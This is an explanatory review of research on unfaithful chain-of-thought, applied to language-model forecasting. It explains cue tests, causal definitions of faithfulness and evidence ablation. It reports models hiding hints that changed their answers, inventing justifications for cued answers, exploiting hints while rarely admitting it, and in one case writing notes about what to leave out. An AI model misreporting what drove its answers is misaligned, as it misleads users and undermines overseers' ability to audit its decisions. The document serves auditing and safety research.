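# Unfaithful chain-of-thought in language-model forecasting and strategic advice

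## What does it mean for a forecast's stated reasons to be unfaithful?

Researchers and companies use large language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, to forecast events such as interest rate cuts, election results and ceasefires. The model usually gives a probability and a few sentences of reasons. Readers can check almost nothing about a probability on its own, so they rely heavily on the reasons when deciding whether to act on it.

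A forecast's stated reasons may be sensible and well sourced and still have little to do with why the model produced that number, and careful reading will not reveal this. Researchers call such reasons unfaithful. They also used the term for explanations of earlier text-processing systems, and now often apply it to chain-of-thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Most of the evidence comes from models answering exam questions, and the few tests on models built to forecast are recent.

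### How a language model forecasts

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet Arena, a live test of forecasting models. Its questions come from Kalshi, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens and nothing if it does not. A contract that trades at 60 cents implies a probability of roughly 60%. The market's rules fix in advance what will count as yes. A separate model with web access searches for recent news and collects headlines, snippets and dates. Every model in the test receives the same news material and the latest market prices, then returns a probability for yes and a short rationale. Once the event has resolved, Yang and colleagues score the probability. They keep the rationale on file, but it does not affect the score.

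*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studies Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model trained for forecasting. The model receives a question with news articles, writes out its reasoning, and ends with a short answer (a name, say) and a probability that the answer is right.

One forecast can therefore come with two pieces of text. The reasoning trace is what the model generates before its answer. It often runs to thousands of words, and users may see all, part or none of it, depending on the product. The rationale is the explanation given to the reader with the number. A grader (a person or model that scores forecasts) often sees only the rationale.

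A model's reasoning trace and its delivered answer can differ a good deal. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 openly available reasoning models 498 multiple-choice exam questions with misleading hints in the prompts, and examined the 10,506 responses in which the model chose the wrong answer that the hint pointed to. Both the trace and the answer contained words that referred to the hint in 32.4% of these responses, only the trace did in 55.4%, only the answer did in 0.5%, and neither did in 11.8%. The trace-only share varied widely between models, from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash.

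Young detected these mentions by matching keywords. "Source" and "pattern" each count as a mention of one kind of hint, but a long trace may contain either word for an unrelated reason. The method also misses paraphrases. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the overall imbalance, which is very large. Anyone who calls a model's reasoning unfaithful should say whether they mean the trace or the rationale, because the trace can mention an influence that the rationale omits.

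### An input matters if changing it changes the answer

In an invented example, a model forecasts whether two warring governments will sign a ceasefire by 31 December. The question resolves yes if both publicly confirm a signed text by that date. The prompt includes a market price of 60% and five articles, which cover newly announced talks, a prisoner exchange, renewed shelling near a border town, a minister's rejection of the draft terms, and a historian's account of earlier truces that collapsed. The model outputs 52%, with a rationale that balances the talks and the prisoner exchange against the shelling and the minister's rejection but omits the market price.

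A reader can't tell from that rationale whether it is faithful, because the model could have written the same words in at least three different cases. It may have reached 52% from the articles without using the price. It may have taken a starting point of 60% from the price and lowered it because of the shelling. Or the articles alone would have led it to 35%, and it raised the figure because of the price.

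If changing an input changes the answer, that input helped cause it, and a faithful explanation includes it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate to one another in guiding the decision. This definition doesn't require the model to narrate every internal computation. In the paper's example, someone asks a model for the perimeter of a triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm, and adds to the prompt the false line that these sum to 32. The model answers 32 without mentioning where it got the figure. The model's other steps may all be correct geometry, but they don't explain the answer.

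The ceasefire rationale would be unfaithful about the market price if the price affected the forecast and the rationale didn't acknowledge it. An auditor can test for an effect by running the same prompt many times with the price and many times without it, then checking whether the average forecast shifts by more than ordinary variation between runs. If the average falls from 52% to 41% when the price is removed, an explanation that cites only articles has left out a cause. If the average stays at 52%, leaving out the price doesn't make the rationale unfaithful. A rationale can also cite a cause that had no effect, for example by presenting the prisoner exchange as decisive when deleting that article doesn't change the forecast.

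Removing an input may not reveal its influence if another input carries much the same information. Traders read the news too, so the price and the articles may overlap, and the forecast can stay at 52% when the auditor removes either one. A rationale that omitted a real contributor would then pass the test. Replacing the 60% with 30% is more revealing because the articles contradict the new number and can't substitute for it, but the result also depends on how the model handles conflicting evidence, which is a slightly different question.

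Many good forecasters would reasonably look at the market price. But an analyst may treat the 52% as an independent reading of five articles and average it with the market price to get 56%. If the price helped produce the 52%, this average counts the market twice.

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) quantify the causal idea in *Walk the Talk?*. In their opening example, they asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations cited traits and skills in 85% of trials and age in 62%, but never gender. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, the model chose the candidate who was now a woman 70% of the time, and its explanations still never mentioned gender.

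Their measure generalises this. To estimate each factor's causal effect, they change its value, hold the other factors fixed, and compute how far the distribution of answers moves, averaged over the alternative values. They use Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. They also compute how often the model's explanations present each factor as an influence. Faithfulness is the correlation between these two quantities across factors, and it is close to 1 when explanations mention the factors with large effects and omit the rest. However, correlation ignores the overall rate of mention, so a model that rarely mentioned any influence would still score well if it mentioned them in the right proportions.

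Tests of faithfulness measure different things, so a percentage of "unfaithful" answers means little unless the reader knows which test produced it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) requires the prompt to affect the answer through the written reasoning, and looks for shortcuts that bypass the text. *RFEval* (2026) requires the reasoning and answer to take a consistent stance, and the output to change when experimenters insert altered reasoning. The ceasefire trace could pass that second test and still omit the price, because the trace might determine the 52% while the price determined which articles the trace dwelt on. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that conclusions can vary with the task and the model because each method is a proxy with its own assumptions, and treats validation as an open problem.

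### Accuracy, calibration and plausibility are separate questions

A faithful explanation can accompany a bad forecast. Suppose a model gives a ceasefire an 85% chance and explains that one article reported an initialled text. Removing the article lowers the forecast to 40%, so the explanation is faithful, but the article was wrong and no ceasefire follows. A model can also forecast well and explain itself unfaithfully, for example by copying the market price and citing diplomacy as its reason for predicting a ceasefire that then happens. Barez and colleagues list sound reasoning among their criteria, but they also concede that a model can reason incorrectly and report that reasoning faithfully. The concession is what matters to an auditor who wants to know what moved a forecast.

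A forecaster is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about a fifth of the events to which it gives 20% should happen. Neither good nor poor calibration shows whether its stated reasons are faithful. Suppose a model gives 20% to each of a hundred ceasefire questions because such questions resolve yes about that often, and twenty do. Its calibration is perfect, but if each forecast comes with a paragraph about that particular conflict, and those details never affected the number, all hundred rationales are unfaithful. Sarfati and colleagues found that Eternis-Forecaster 8B stated about 50% confidence on average and was right about 37% of the time. This shows that the model was overconfident, but not whether its stated reasons were the real ones.

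Plausibility, or how convincing an explanation is to people, is the easiest of these to mistake for faithfulness. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe a hypothetical system that highlights the words supposedly behind its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon do better with the highlights, because the more sensible-looking ones appear with correct answers, yet the highlights have no connection to how the system decided. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of an explanation measures its plausibility and should play no part in testing faithfulness. A grader who finds the ceasefire rationale thoughtful has learned something about the prose, and perhaps about the quality of the argument, but not whether the price affected the forecast.

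### Why a probability is hard to audit

Probability forecasts are usually scored with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), averaged over questions. Lower is better. If the governments sign, the model's 52% scores (0.52 − 1)² = 0.2304. If they don't, it scores 0.52² = 0.2704. The market's 60% would score 0.16 if they sign and 0.36 if they don't. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. Yang and colleagues report scores between 0.184 and 0.219 for five representative models on 1,367 events that resolved before 11 October 2025, and 0.187 for the market.

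Forecasters get the best expected score by stating honest probabilities. If the true chance of yes is *p* and the forecaster states *f*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)². The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when *f* equals *p*. Yang and colleagues give the example of an event whose true chance is 60%. Alice says 60% and Bob says 100%. Both would bet on yes, so they are right equally often, but Alice's expected score is 0.24 and Bob's is 0.40.

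In the ceasefire example, if the true chance was 60%, stating 52% instead of 60% raises the expected Brier score by only 0.0064. On any single question, luck moves the difference between the two scores by far more than that. It would take about 600 independent questions of this kind for the average difference to be two standard errors from zero. The ceasefire question resolves only once, so its outcome can't show that 52% was wrong, and it is even weaker evidence about whether the stated reasons were the real ones.

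An input's influence is easier to detect in multiple-choice answers than in forecasts. When an experiment plants a hint in a multiple-choice question, a hint that works visibly changes the answer, for example from B to C. A market price may move a forecast only from 49% to 52%, so someone has to decide how large a shift counts. Sarfati and colleagues, who remove one article at a time, use a threshold of five percentage points. That seems sensible, but it is a convention. Four articles that each move the forecast by four points could together shift it by sixteen, and none would meet the threshold.

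A rationale should show what influenced the forecast and by how much. Saying that markets "also lean towards a deal" acknowledges the price, but is still misleading if the price largely determined the forecast. Jacovi and Goldberg wanted to grade explanations by degree of faithfulness instead of dividing them into faithful and unfaithful, and it is hard to see how else to assess explanations of probabilities.

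Answers to the same prompt also vary between runs, because language models choose each word partly at random, to a degree set by a parameter called temperature. Sarfati and colleagues drew ten responses to each of 296 questions at ten temperatures. As the temperature rose, the share of responses that matched a question's most common answer fell from 66% to 30%, while accuracy and average confidence barely changed except at the highest temperatures. Suppose the ceasefire forecast varies between runs with a standard deviation of six points. The difference between one run with the price and one without would then have a standard deviation of about 8.5 points from chance alone, enough to hide a modest real effect. Averaging ten runs on each side reduces that to 2.7 points. Averaging three reduces it only to 4.9, almost as large as a five-point threshold. For this reason, Sarfati and colleagues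 average several responses per prompt and rerun the unaltered prompts as a control.

Averaging measures the price's effect across the whole set of runs, but the reader has one rationale from one run. The auditor can show that the price raises forecasts on this question by eleven points on average, and from that can only infer that it raised this particular forecast. The inference is usually safe when the effect is large.

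### A human precedent

Psychologists described a similar problem in people nearly fifty years ago. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often cannot report accurately what influenced their judgements. When asked for reasons, people rely on a general theory of what would plausibly cause such a judgement, and their answer is right when the theory happens to be right. In the best-known demonstration, 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied that it had influenced them when the interviewer asked.

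A less famous study in the same article is closer to the ceasefire case. Sixty students guessed how people had behaved on average in three experiments, and some of them first learned how one supposedly random participant had behaved. That information sometimes pulled their guesses strongly towards it and sometimes had no effect, but the students reported the same moderate reliance on it either way. An auditor would want nearly the same design, with a market price in place of the single participant's behaviour.

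Nisbett and Wilson themselves raised some of the objections to the sceptical reading of this work. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and they acknowledged that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found people far more accurate about ordinary choices between homes or films. The average correlation between the importance participants said they gave each attribute and the importance their choices revealed ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across three studies. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that shelf position is a cause of the decision process but not part of it, so failing to name it is not a failure of introspection. That may be fair to the shoppers, but someone auditing a forecast still needs to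 know what caused it.

Language models may produce their explanations quite differently from people, so the human results are no evidence about models. The method still applies, and it works better on a model. A shopper who has chosen a pair of stockings can't choose again with no memory of the first time, so a study like this infers the effect of position from a whole group. An auditor can ask the same model the same ceasefire question a hundred times, with and without the price, and the model has no memory of earlier runs.

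## How often do models leave out a cue that changed their answer?

Researchers have mostly made this with-and-without comparison on multiple-choice exam questions. They add a cue to the prompt, such as a remark that a professor favours option C, and look for a mention of it in the model's reasoning. The cue usually points to a wrong option, so if a model that usually answers such questions correctly chooses that option, the cue is probably the cause.

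### The cue test, step by step

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the standard test. The tester asks the model a plain question, records the answer and the reasoning trace, and then asks again with the cue added. The cue counts as having influenced the model only if the second answer differs from the first and matches the cued option. The acknowledgement rate is the share of these influenced cases in which the second trace acknowledges the cue.

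In an invented example, a tester asks a model 200 questions, with and without a cue that names one of the options. Without the cue, the model picks the named option on 20 questions. With the cue, it picks that option on the same 20 and on 50 more. Only the 50 switches count as influenced, because the model gave the other 20 answers anyway. The model mentions the cue in its traces for 20 of the 50 switches, an acknowledgement rate of 40%. If the tester had counted all 70 matching answers, and the model had mentioned the cue in only 2 of the extra 20, the rate would have been 22 out of 70, or 31%, only because the count included answers that the cue hadn't changed.

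A second model switches its answer on 10 of the 200 questions and mentions the cue once. Its acknowledgement rate is therefore 10%, compared with 40% for the first model, but it has only 9 switched answers that don't mention the cue, while the first model has 30. The acknowledgement rate is the right figure for estimating whether a trace will mention a cue that is already known to have changed the answer. The right figure for how often a model's answers depend on an unmentioned cue is the share of all 200 questions, which is 4.5% for the second model and 15% for the first.

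Some switches also happen by chance, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on models' explanations of themselves, warns against treating one run as definitive evidence. Suppose rerunning the 200 plain questions moves 8 answers to the option the cue names. Then the cue probably didn't cause about 8 of the first model's 50 switches. If all 8 are among the 30 switches where the model didn't mention the cue, the model omitted a cue that changed its answer in 22 of 42 cases, or 52%, instead of 60%.

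### How the test developed

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Turpin and colleagues (2023), made the test well known. By Young's account, they took questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and added features that favoured a particular answer. Some prompts arranged the answers in the worked examples in a positional pattern, and others attributed an answer to an authority. These features systematically shifted the models' answers, but the models' explanations never mentioned the features. A blog post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, describes the logic of the design. If the written reasoning looks alike across cases but the answer still changes with the added feature, the prompt must be affecting the answer by some route other than the written reasoning.

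Companies later began to train reasoning models, which write long traces before they answer. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that these models mention cues significantly more often than models without such training, and suggested that rewards based on fixed rules may have encouraged this.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tested how far the improvement went. Young reports that Anthropic's researchers added six kinds of hint to questions from MMLU, which covers 57 school and professional subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Traces that left the hint out tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. Further training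 that rewarded correct answers raised the acknowledgement rates modestly before they levelled off. In a related experiment, training led models to exploit hints more and more, but their traces mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

### Twelve open-weight models

*Lie to Me* extends Anthropic's design to the 12 open-weight reasoning models described earlier (anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters). Young made 41,832 runs on the 498 questions. He excluded one cue that only reordered the options, and found 10,276 cases in which another cue had changed the answer. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found an acknowledgement of the cue in the model's reasoning in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size barely predicted it.

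A second classifier gave an overall figure of 82.6% for the same 10,276 cases. It accepted any trace that contained a phrase from a list, such as "the professor said", and passed only the rest to a panel of three models. Claude Sonnet 4 instead judged in every case whether the trace relied on the cue to reach its answer. The table compares the two results with the keyword counts from Young's other paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say*.

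| Cue | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by phrase list and panel | Keywords in the trace but not the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor favours the option | 53.9% | 97.3% | 38.7% |
| The model supposedly chose it in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% | 72.2% |
| Tags in the prompt list it as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% | 55.4% |
| An automated grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% | 56.2% |
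| Someone obtained it from the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% | 62.7% |

For the professor cue, the result depends heavily on the choice of classifier. Nearly every trace mentions the professor, but Claude Sonnet 4 classified over two-fifths of the traces as not relying on his opinion. Many of these probably report the opinion in passing and then argue for the option on other grounds. A check that only looks for mentions would also pass a forecast that notes the market price in passing, even if the price determined the forecast.

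Some models' ranks change a lot between the two classifiers, so Young's results don't strongly support his claim that the relative rankings stay stable. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh by Claude Sonnet 4's judgement, with 68.3%, and first by the phrase list and panel, with 98.9%. OLMo-3.1-32B-Think drops from third to ninth.

Results also differ between studies. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the cue in 74.8% of cases in Young's study, nearly double the 39% Anthropic reported. Young suggests that his cues were more explicit, that the model may have changed since Anthropic's test, and that his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. A model's acknowledgement rate therefore can't be carried over to a new kind of cue, such as a market price.

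These studies use misleading cues, but a market price is usually a helpful one. In a study that Young cites, Cornish and Rogers (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles with hints, and it acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. The result covers only one model and one type of puzzle, but if forecasting models behave similarly, studies with misleading cues will understate how often these models leave out helpful ones.

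### Cues that appear in the trace but not in the answer

Young's keyword counts in *Lie to Me* show the same gap between trace and answer as his other paper. About 87.5% of traces contained words that referred to the cue, compared with about 28.6% of answers. The figures were 93.0% and exactly zero for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and 99.3% and 79.9% for Qwen3.5-27B, so a gap this large is not inevitable in reasoning models.

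Young also read more than 60 cases, and in most of those with a large gap the visible answer was a single letter. The trace reached the right option, then mentioned the conflicting cue and switched to the option it suggested, but the visible answer was only "C". An answer like this leaves out the cue because it leaves out all the reasoning. Some models also ran out of space before finishing the answer, which slightly inflated the gap. Forecasting prompts require a rationale, so the figures from one-letter answers are weak evidence of what a model would leave out of a forecast.

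In a rarer but more relevant pattern, the model justifies the cued option in its answer with an argument that wasn't in its trace. On a question about diabetic patients with catheters, DeepSeek-R1's trace noted that high blood sugar encourages bacteria, which supported option B, but the cue pointed to D. Its answer didn't mention the cue. It justified D by claiming that such patients produce more dilute urine, which leaves fewer minerals to build up on the catheter, a mechanism that appeared nowhere in the trace. In a few other cases, GPT-OSS-120B wrote instructions to itself in its trace about what to leave out of the answer.

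Even with access to the trace, readers can't detect every cue that influenced an answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, 11.8% of cases had no keyword in either the trace or the answer. The share depended heavily on the cue, at 2.4% for the professor, around 17% for the supposed earlier answer, and 38% when the only cue was that the wrong option always came first. The last figure rests on just 186 cases, but it fits Turpin's finding that models rarely mention positional patterns.

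It is also unclear which answers the 11.8% is a percentage of. The paper describes its cases as answers that matched the cue instead of the correct option, without requiring that the model answered differently when there was no cue. The models got about 20% of the plain questions wrong, and Young chose the cued option at random from the three wrong ones, so about a third of those errors would have matched the cue anyway. That is roughly 2,000 answers across the five cues in the table. Yet the paper has only 44 more cases for these cues than *Lie to Me*, which did require a changed answer. The two analyses probably used the same filter, but the published counts don't show which one. If the filter didn't require a changed answer, about a fifth of the cases may involve no influence from the cue, and some of the traces that don't mention the cue had no influence to acknowledge.

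Models can fail to disclose an influence even when it is in their own reasoning trace. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), experimenters inserted thoughts into the trace, such as the thought that the model should avoid mentioning Lincoln. The insertions sharply reduced how often the models gave answers that they otherwise gave more than 99% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed the inserted thought in 35.3% of cases when it was plausible and in 5.1% when it was extreme. For the much smaller Qwen3-8B, the rates were 14.2% and 1.0%.

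### Contradictory answers without any planted cue

All these experiments plant something in the prompt or the trace, so they leave open whether models also misreport their reasons when nobody is trying to mislead them. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested this with ordinary factual comparisons in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They asked models whether X is larger, later or further south than Y, then asked the same question with X and Y swapped in a separate conversation. One correct answer must be yes and the other no.

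In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, had to say whether the Ajay River lies south of the Salar de Arizaro. It reasoned that the answer is no because the river is in India, in the northern hemisphere, and the salt flat is in Argentina, in the southern. It said no in 198 of 200 runs. By the same argument, it should have said yes when asked whether the Salar de Arizaro lies south of the Ajay River, but it said no in 126 of 200 runs. In the example that the paper prints, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. A reader who saw only one of these arguments might find it convincing.

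Arcuschin and colleagues built 4,834 such pairs and drew ten responses to each question from 15 models. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Across all questions of that type (say, which of two books is shorter), the model leaned towards yes or towards no by at least five points.
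- The version that it got wrong was the one where the correct answer went against this lean.

The conditions pick out pairs in which a general lean towards one answer, never mentioned in the reasoning, seems to have decided the model's answers. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.49% of all pairs, compared with 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning allowance. These rates aren't comparable with those in the cue studies, which count only cases where a cue had changed the answer. With a much larger reasoning allowance, Claude 3.7 Sonnet became slightly less faithful, partly because it made up reasons for answers to questions it had previously declined for lack of information.

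Some of these unfaithful pairs may come from inconsistent recall rather than rationalisation. Changing the order of the names may change which facts the model recalls, such as a film's release date, and so change its answer. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge they haven't ruled this out. But in a median of 18% of unfaithful pairs, the model used the same facts both times and changed only the argument, which inconsistent recall can't explain. In about half of the pairs, the only sign of unfaithfulness was a changed fact, so the case for rationalisation is weaker in those.

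Ambiguous questions had inflated the rates in earlier versions of the result. After five rounds of removing them, the range of rates across models fell from 3.2–19.6% to 0.04–13.5%. When the researchers drew many more responses from the models with the lowest rates, about three-quarters of the unfaithful pairs still counted as unfaithful.

This test would be harder to run on forecasts. Arcuschin and colleagues note that unfaithfulness is difficult to detect where several arguments can be valid, and someone can argue sensibly both for and against a ceasefire. An auditor could still ask the reversed question and check whether the model's probabilities for a ceasefire and for no ceasefire add up to 100%. A sum of 115% would show that the wording had moved at least one of the forecasts, but not which rationale was at fault.

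### Does silence about a cue prove unfaithfulness?

*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), an earlier version of the paper by Barez and colleagues, estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain-of-thought also presented it as a way to interpret the model. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reply that the case against interpreting models this way relies too heavily on the cue test. Any explanation in words compresses a large computation, so it has to leave things out. A trace that omits the cue may still accurately describe the part of the process it covers.

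Three small models reproduced the familiar result. On everyday science and general-knowledge questions, they left out the cue in at least 80% of the cases where they had switched to the answer it suggested. One of the other tests run on the same traces replaced each trace with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for one model, so those traces had contributed to the answer even though they never named the cue.

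Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many responses to each question and estimated the probability that at least one of *k* responses would mention the cue. If *n* responses switch to the cued option and *c* of them mention the cue, this probability is 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* responses from *n*. With a professor's opinion as the cue, one model reached about 90% at *k* = 16. They read this as a sign that the model could report the cue but often lacked the space to do so.

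A model that mentions the cue in only 13% of its responses has about a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in sixteen, so a high rate over sixteen attempts is less reassuring than it seems. Someone who receives a forecast normally gets one rationale, which at that rate would omit the cue about seven times out of eight. Zaman and Srivastava answer the charge of cherry-picking by noting that the curve stays nearly flat for other cues, such as answer tags hidden in the prompt. But it would also stay nearly flat if the models mentioned those cues in one response out of a thousand, because the chance of a mention in sixteen attempts would still be less than 2%.

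The researchers' best evidence comes from recombining prompts and traces. They took a trace that was influenced by the cue but didn't mention it, and attached it to the question without the cue. The probability of the cued answer rose, which they call the indirect effect because the cue acts through the trace. The direct effect is the change from adding the cue to the question while keeping the trace the model wrote without it. In an invented example, the cued option has a probability of 10% with neither change, 40% with only the new trace, and 35% with only the cue, so the indirect effect is 30 points and the direct effect is 25. With the professor cue, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions, so these traces affected the answer and didn't just justify it afterward.

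The paper used an unreliable model to judge whether a trace mentioned the cue. The model's precision was 36% and its recall 31%, so most of the mentions it reported were wrong, and it missed most of the real ones. Zaman and Srivastava reran two of their tests using only traces with no cue words, and the findings held.

Much of this dispute is about what an explanation is for. Zaman and Srivastava show convincingly that a trace can help produce an answer without naming the cue, and that "unfaithful" is too crude a word for every omission. But under the definition by Barez and colleagues, a faithful explanation has to identify the causes of an answer, and a cue that changed the answer is one of them. Whether or not we call the omission unfaithful, a trace that helped produce the ceasefire forecast can still leave the reader unaware that the forecast depends on the market price.

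### Whether traces are still informative

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, used a less demanding standard in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). A trace meets it if it contains enough for someone to notice what the model is doing, even if it isn't a full account. METR's researchers pointed out that Anthropic's cues were so simple that a model could use them without writing anything down, so it had little need to mention them. They wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty, including some that worked only if the model first solved a small puzzle, and attached them to mathematics problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts. The answers were whole numbers rather than multiple-choice options, which made lucky guesses very unlikely.

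When the clue was too hard to use without written reasoning, the model nearly always showed its work in the trace. METR examined 21,272 such runs and found three in which the model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue. METR also gave another model, OpenAI's o3, only the problem, the trace and the output, and asked it whether the solver had used a clue. o3 correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that had used one, and about the same share when the clue was simple. It wrongly flagged 3.8% of the runs without a clue. At that error rate, if only one run in a hundred used a clue, about four in five of the runs o3 flagged would be false positives.

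A market price is a simple clue in METR's sense, because a model can use "60%" without any written reasoning, so the finding about complex clues doesn't apply to it. The detector's success with simple clues is more encouraging, but it may be partly due to the use of math problems. When a model correctly answers a problem it can't solve, the lack of a derivation in the trace is conspicuous, and a forecast of 52% offers no comparable sign. METR also used a prompt it admits was unnatural to make the models rely on clues they otherwise tended to ignore, and that prompt may have made them more likely to mention the clues.

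Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that tests built on planted cues or reasoning errors stop working as models improve, because better models are fooled less often. They instead measure how much a model's explanation helps predict its other answers. One model judges a case, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model predicts the first model's answer for a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the improvement in accuracy divided by the largest possible improvement. If the predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the score is (0.80 − 0.70)/(1 − 0.70), or about 33%.

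Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases drawn from real data on health, business and ethics, every model's explanations improved raw accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The scores ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those of other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that models know something about their own decisions that outsiders don't.

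The explanations also sometimes misled all five predictor models about the next case. This happened with between 5% and 15% of explanations, and with about 7% among the most capable models. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men, contrary to that explanation.

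This is the best evidence so far that explanations contain information about how a model decides. It doesn't replace the cue test, because the score reflects only the features that differ between the paired cases. If an auditor built the pairs by changing the news articles and kept the market price at 60% throughout, a rationale could score highly by describing well how the model used the articles, without mentioning the price.

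## Does a forecaster's reasoning change when its evidence changes?

Forecasting prompts usually contain news articles, and if removing one changes the forecast, faithful reasoning should change too. Sarfati and colleagues tested this on Eternis-Forecaster 8B by removing one article at a time, a method known as evidence ablation, and then by adding a false article. They compared how much the answer changed with how much the reasoning changed, an approach they credit to a 2026 paper by Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva, *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*. As that title suggests, the results depend a good deal on how one measures the change.

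### The model and its questions

Eternis, a company that develops forecasting models, made Eternis-Forecaster 8B from Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with eight billion parameters. The company used reinforcement learning, in which the model answers questions whose outcomes are already known and training strengthens whatever produced the correct answers.

The questions come from OpenForesight, a dataset that Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*. One language model reads a news article and writes up to three questions that the article answers. Another discards questions that the article doesn't clearly settle, and rewrites wording that gives the answer away. One question is who will become Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025 (the answer is Yulia Svyrydenko). To keep the outcome out of the prompt, Chandak and colleagues supply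 only passages from articles published at least a month before the question resolves. Accuracy rose as they added passages, but levelled off after five.

Sarfati and colleagues used 489 of the test and validation questions and rebuilt the prompts with about half as much article text. They haven't published this version. The prompts for 354 of these questions contained at least one article, and about 3.7 on average. The model's accuracy depended heavily on whether the prompt contained the correct answer. It was right 86% to 94% of the time when the prompt did and 26% to 33% when it didn't, depending on the version of the data.

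### Removing one article at a time

Sarfati and colleagues used 354 questions, whose prompts contained 1,303 articles in total. For each article, they made a copy of the question's prompt with that article removed and the rest renumbered. They drew three responses to this copy, averaged the stated probabilities, and compared the result with the average from three responses to the complete prompt.

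Changes in the reasoning are harder to measure because two traces written from the same prompt also differ. The researchers averaged two measures of similarity between traces. The first, Jaccard similarity, is the number of distinct words that appear in both traces divided by the number that appear in either. If 300 distinct words appear in both traces and 500 appear in at least one, the score is 0.6. The second measure compares the traces as sequences of characters.

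They then compared the original traces' average similarity to one another with their average similarity to the traces written without the article. If these averages were 0.50 and 0.44, the difference of 0.06 would measure how much the reasoning changed beyond the variation from sampling alone. They counted the reasoning as unchanged if the difference was zero or less.

Removals that moved the forecast further also tended to change the text more, but the link was weak. The Spearman correlation, which compares the rank order of two sets of values and runs from −1 to 1, was 0.215. The forecast moved by more than five points in 460 of the 1,303 cases. In 107 of those, or 23%, the text changed no more than it would from sampling noise. Sarfati and colleagues call this stealth influence.

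The 23% figure depends on one measurement of the forecast and one of the text, and both have problems. Taken at face value, it means that for nearly a quarter of the articles that mattered, removing the article did not visibly change the reasoning.

### Some of the forecast shifts may be noise

An average of three responses still varies a good deal. If single forecasts vary with a standard deviation of six points, as in the earlier ceasefire example, about 31% of removals that have no effect would still appear to move the forecast by more than five points. With a standard deviation of three points, only 4% would. In the experiment, 35% of removals did. How many of the 460 shifts are genuine therefore depends largely on the model's actual standard deviation, which the paper doesn't give. Sarfati and colleagues expected the shifts to stand out from ordinary variation, but they don't report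 how often two sets of responses to the same prompt differ by more than five points.

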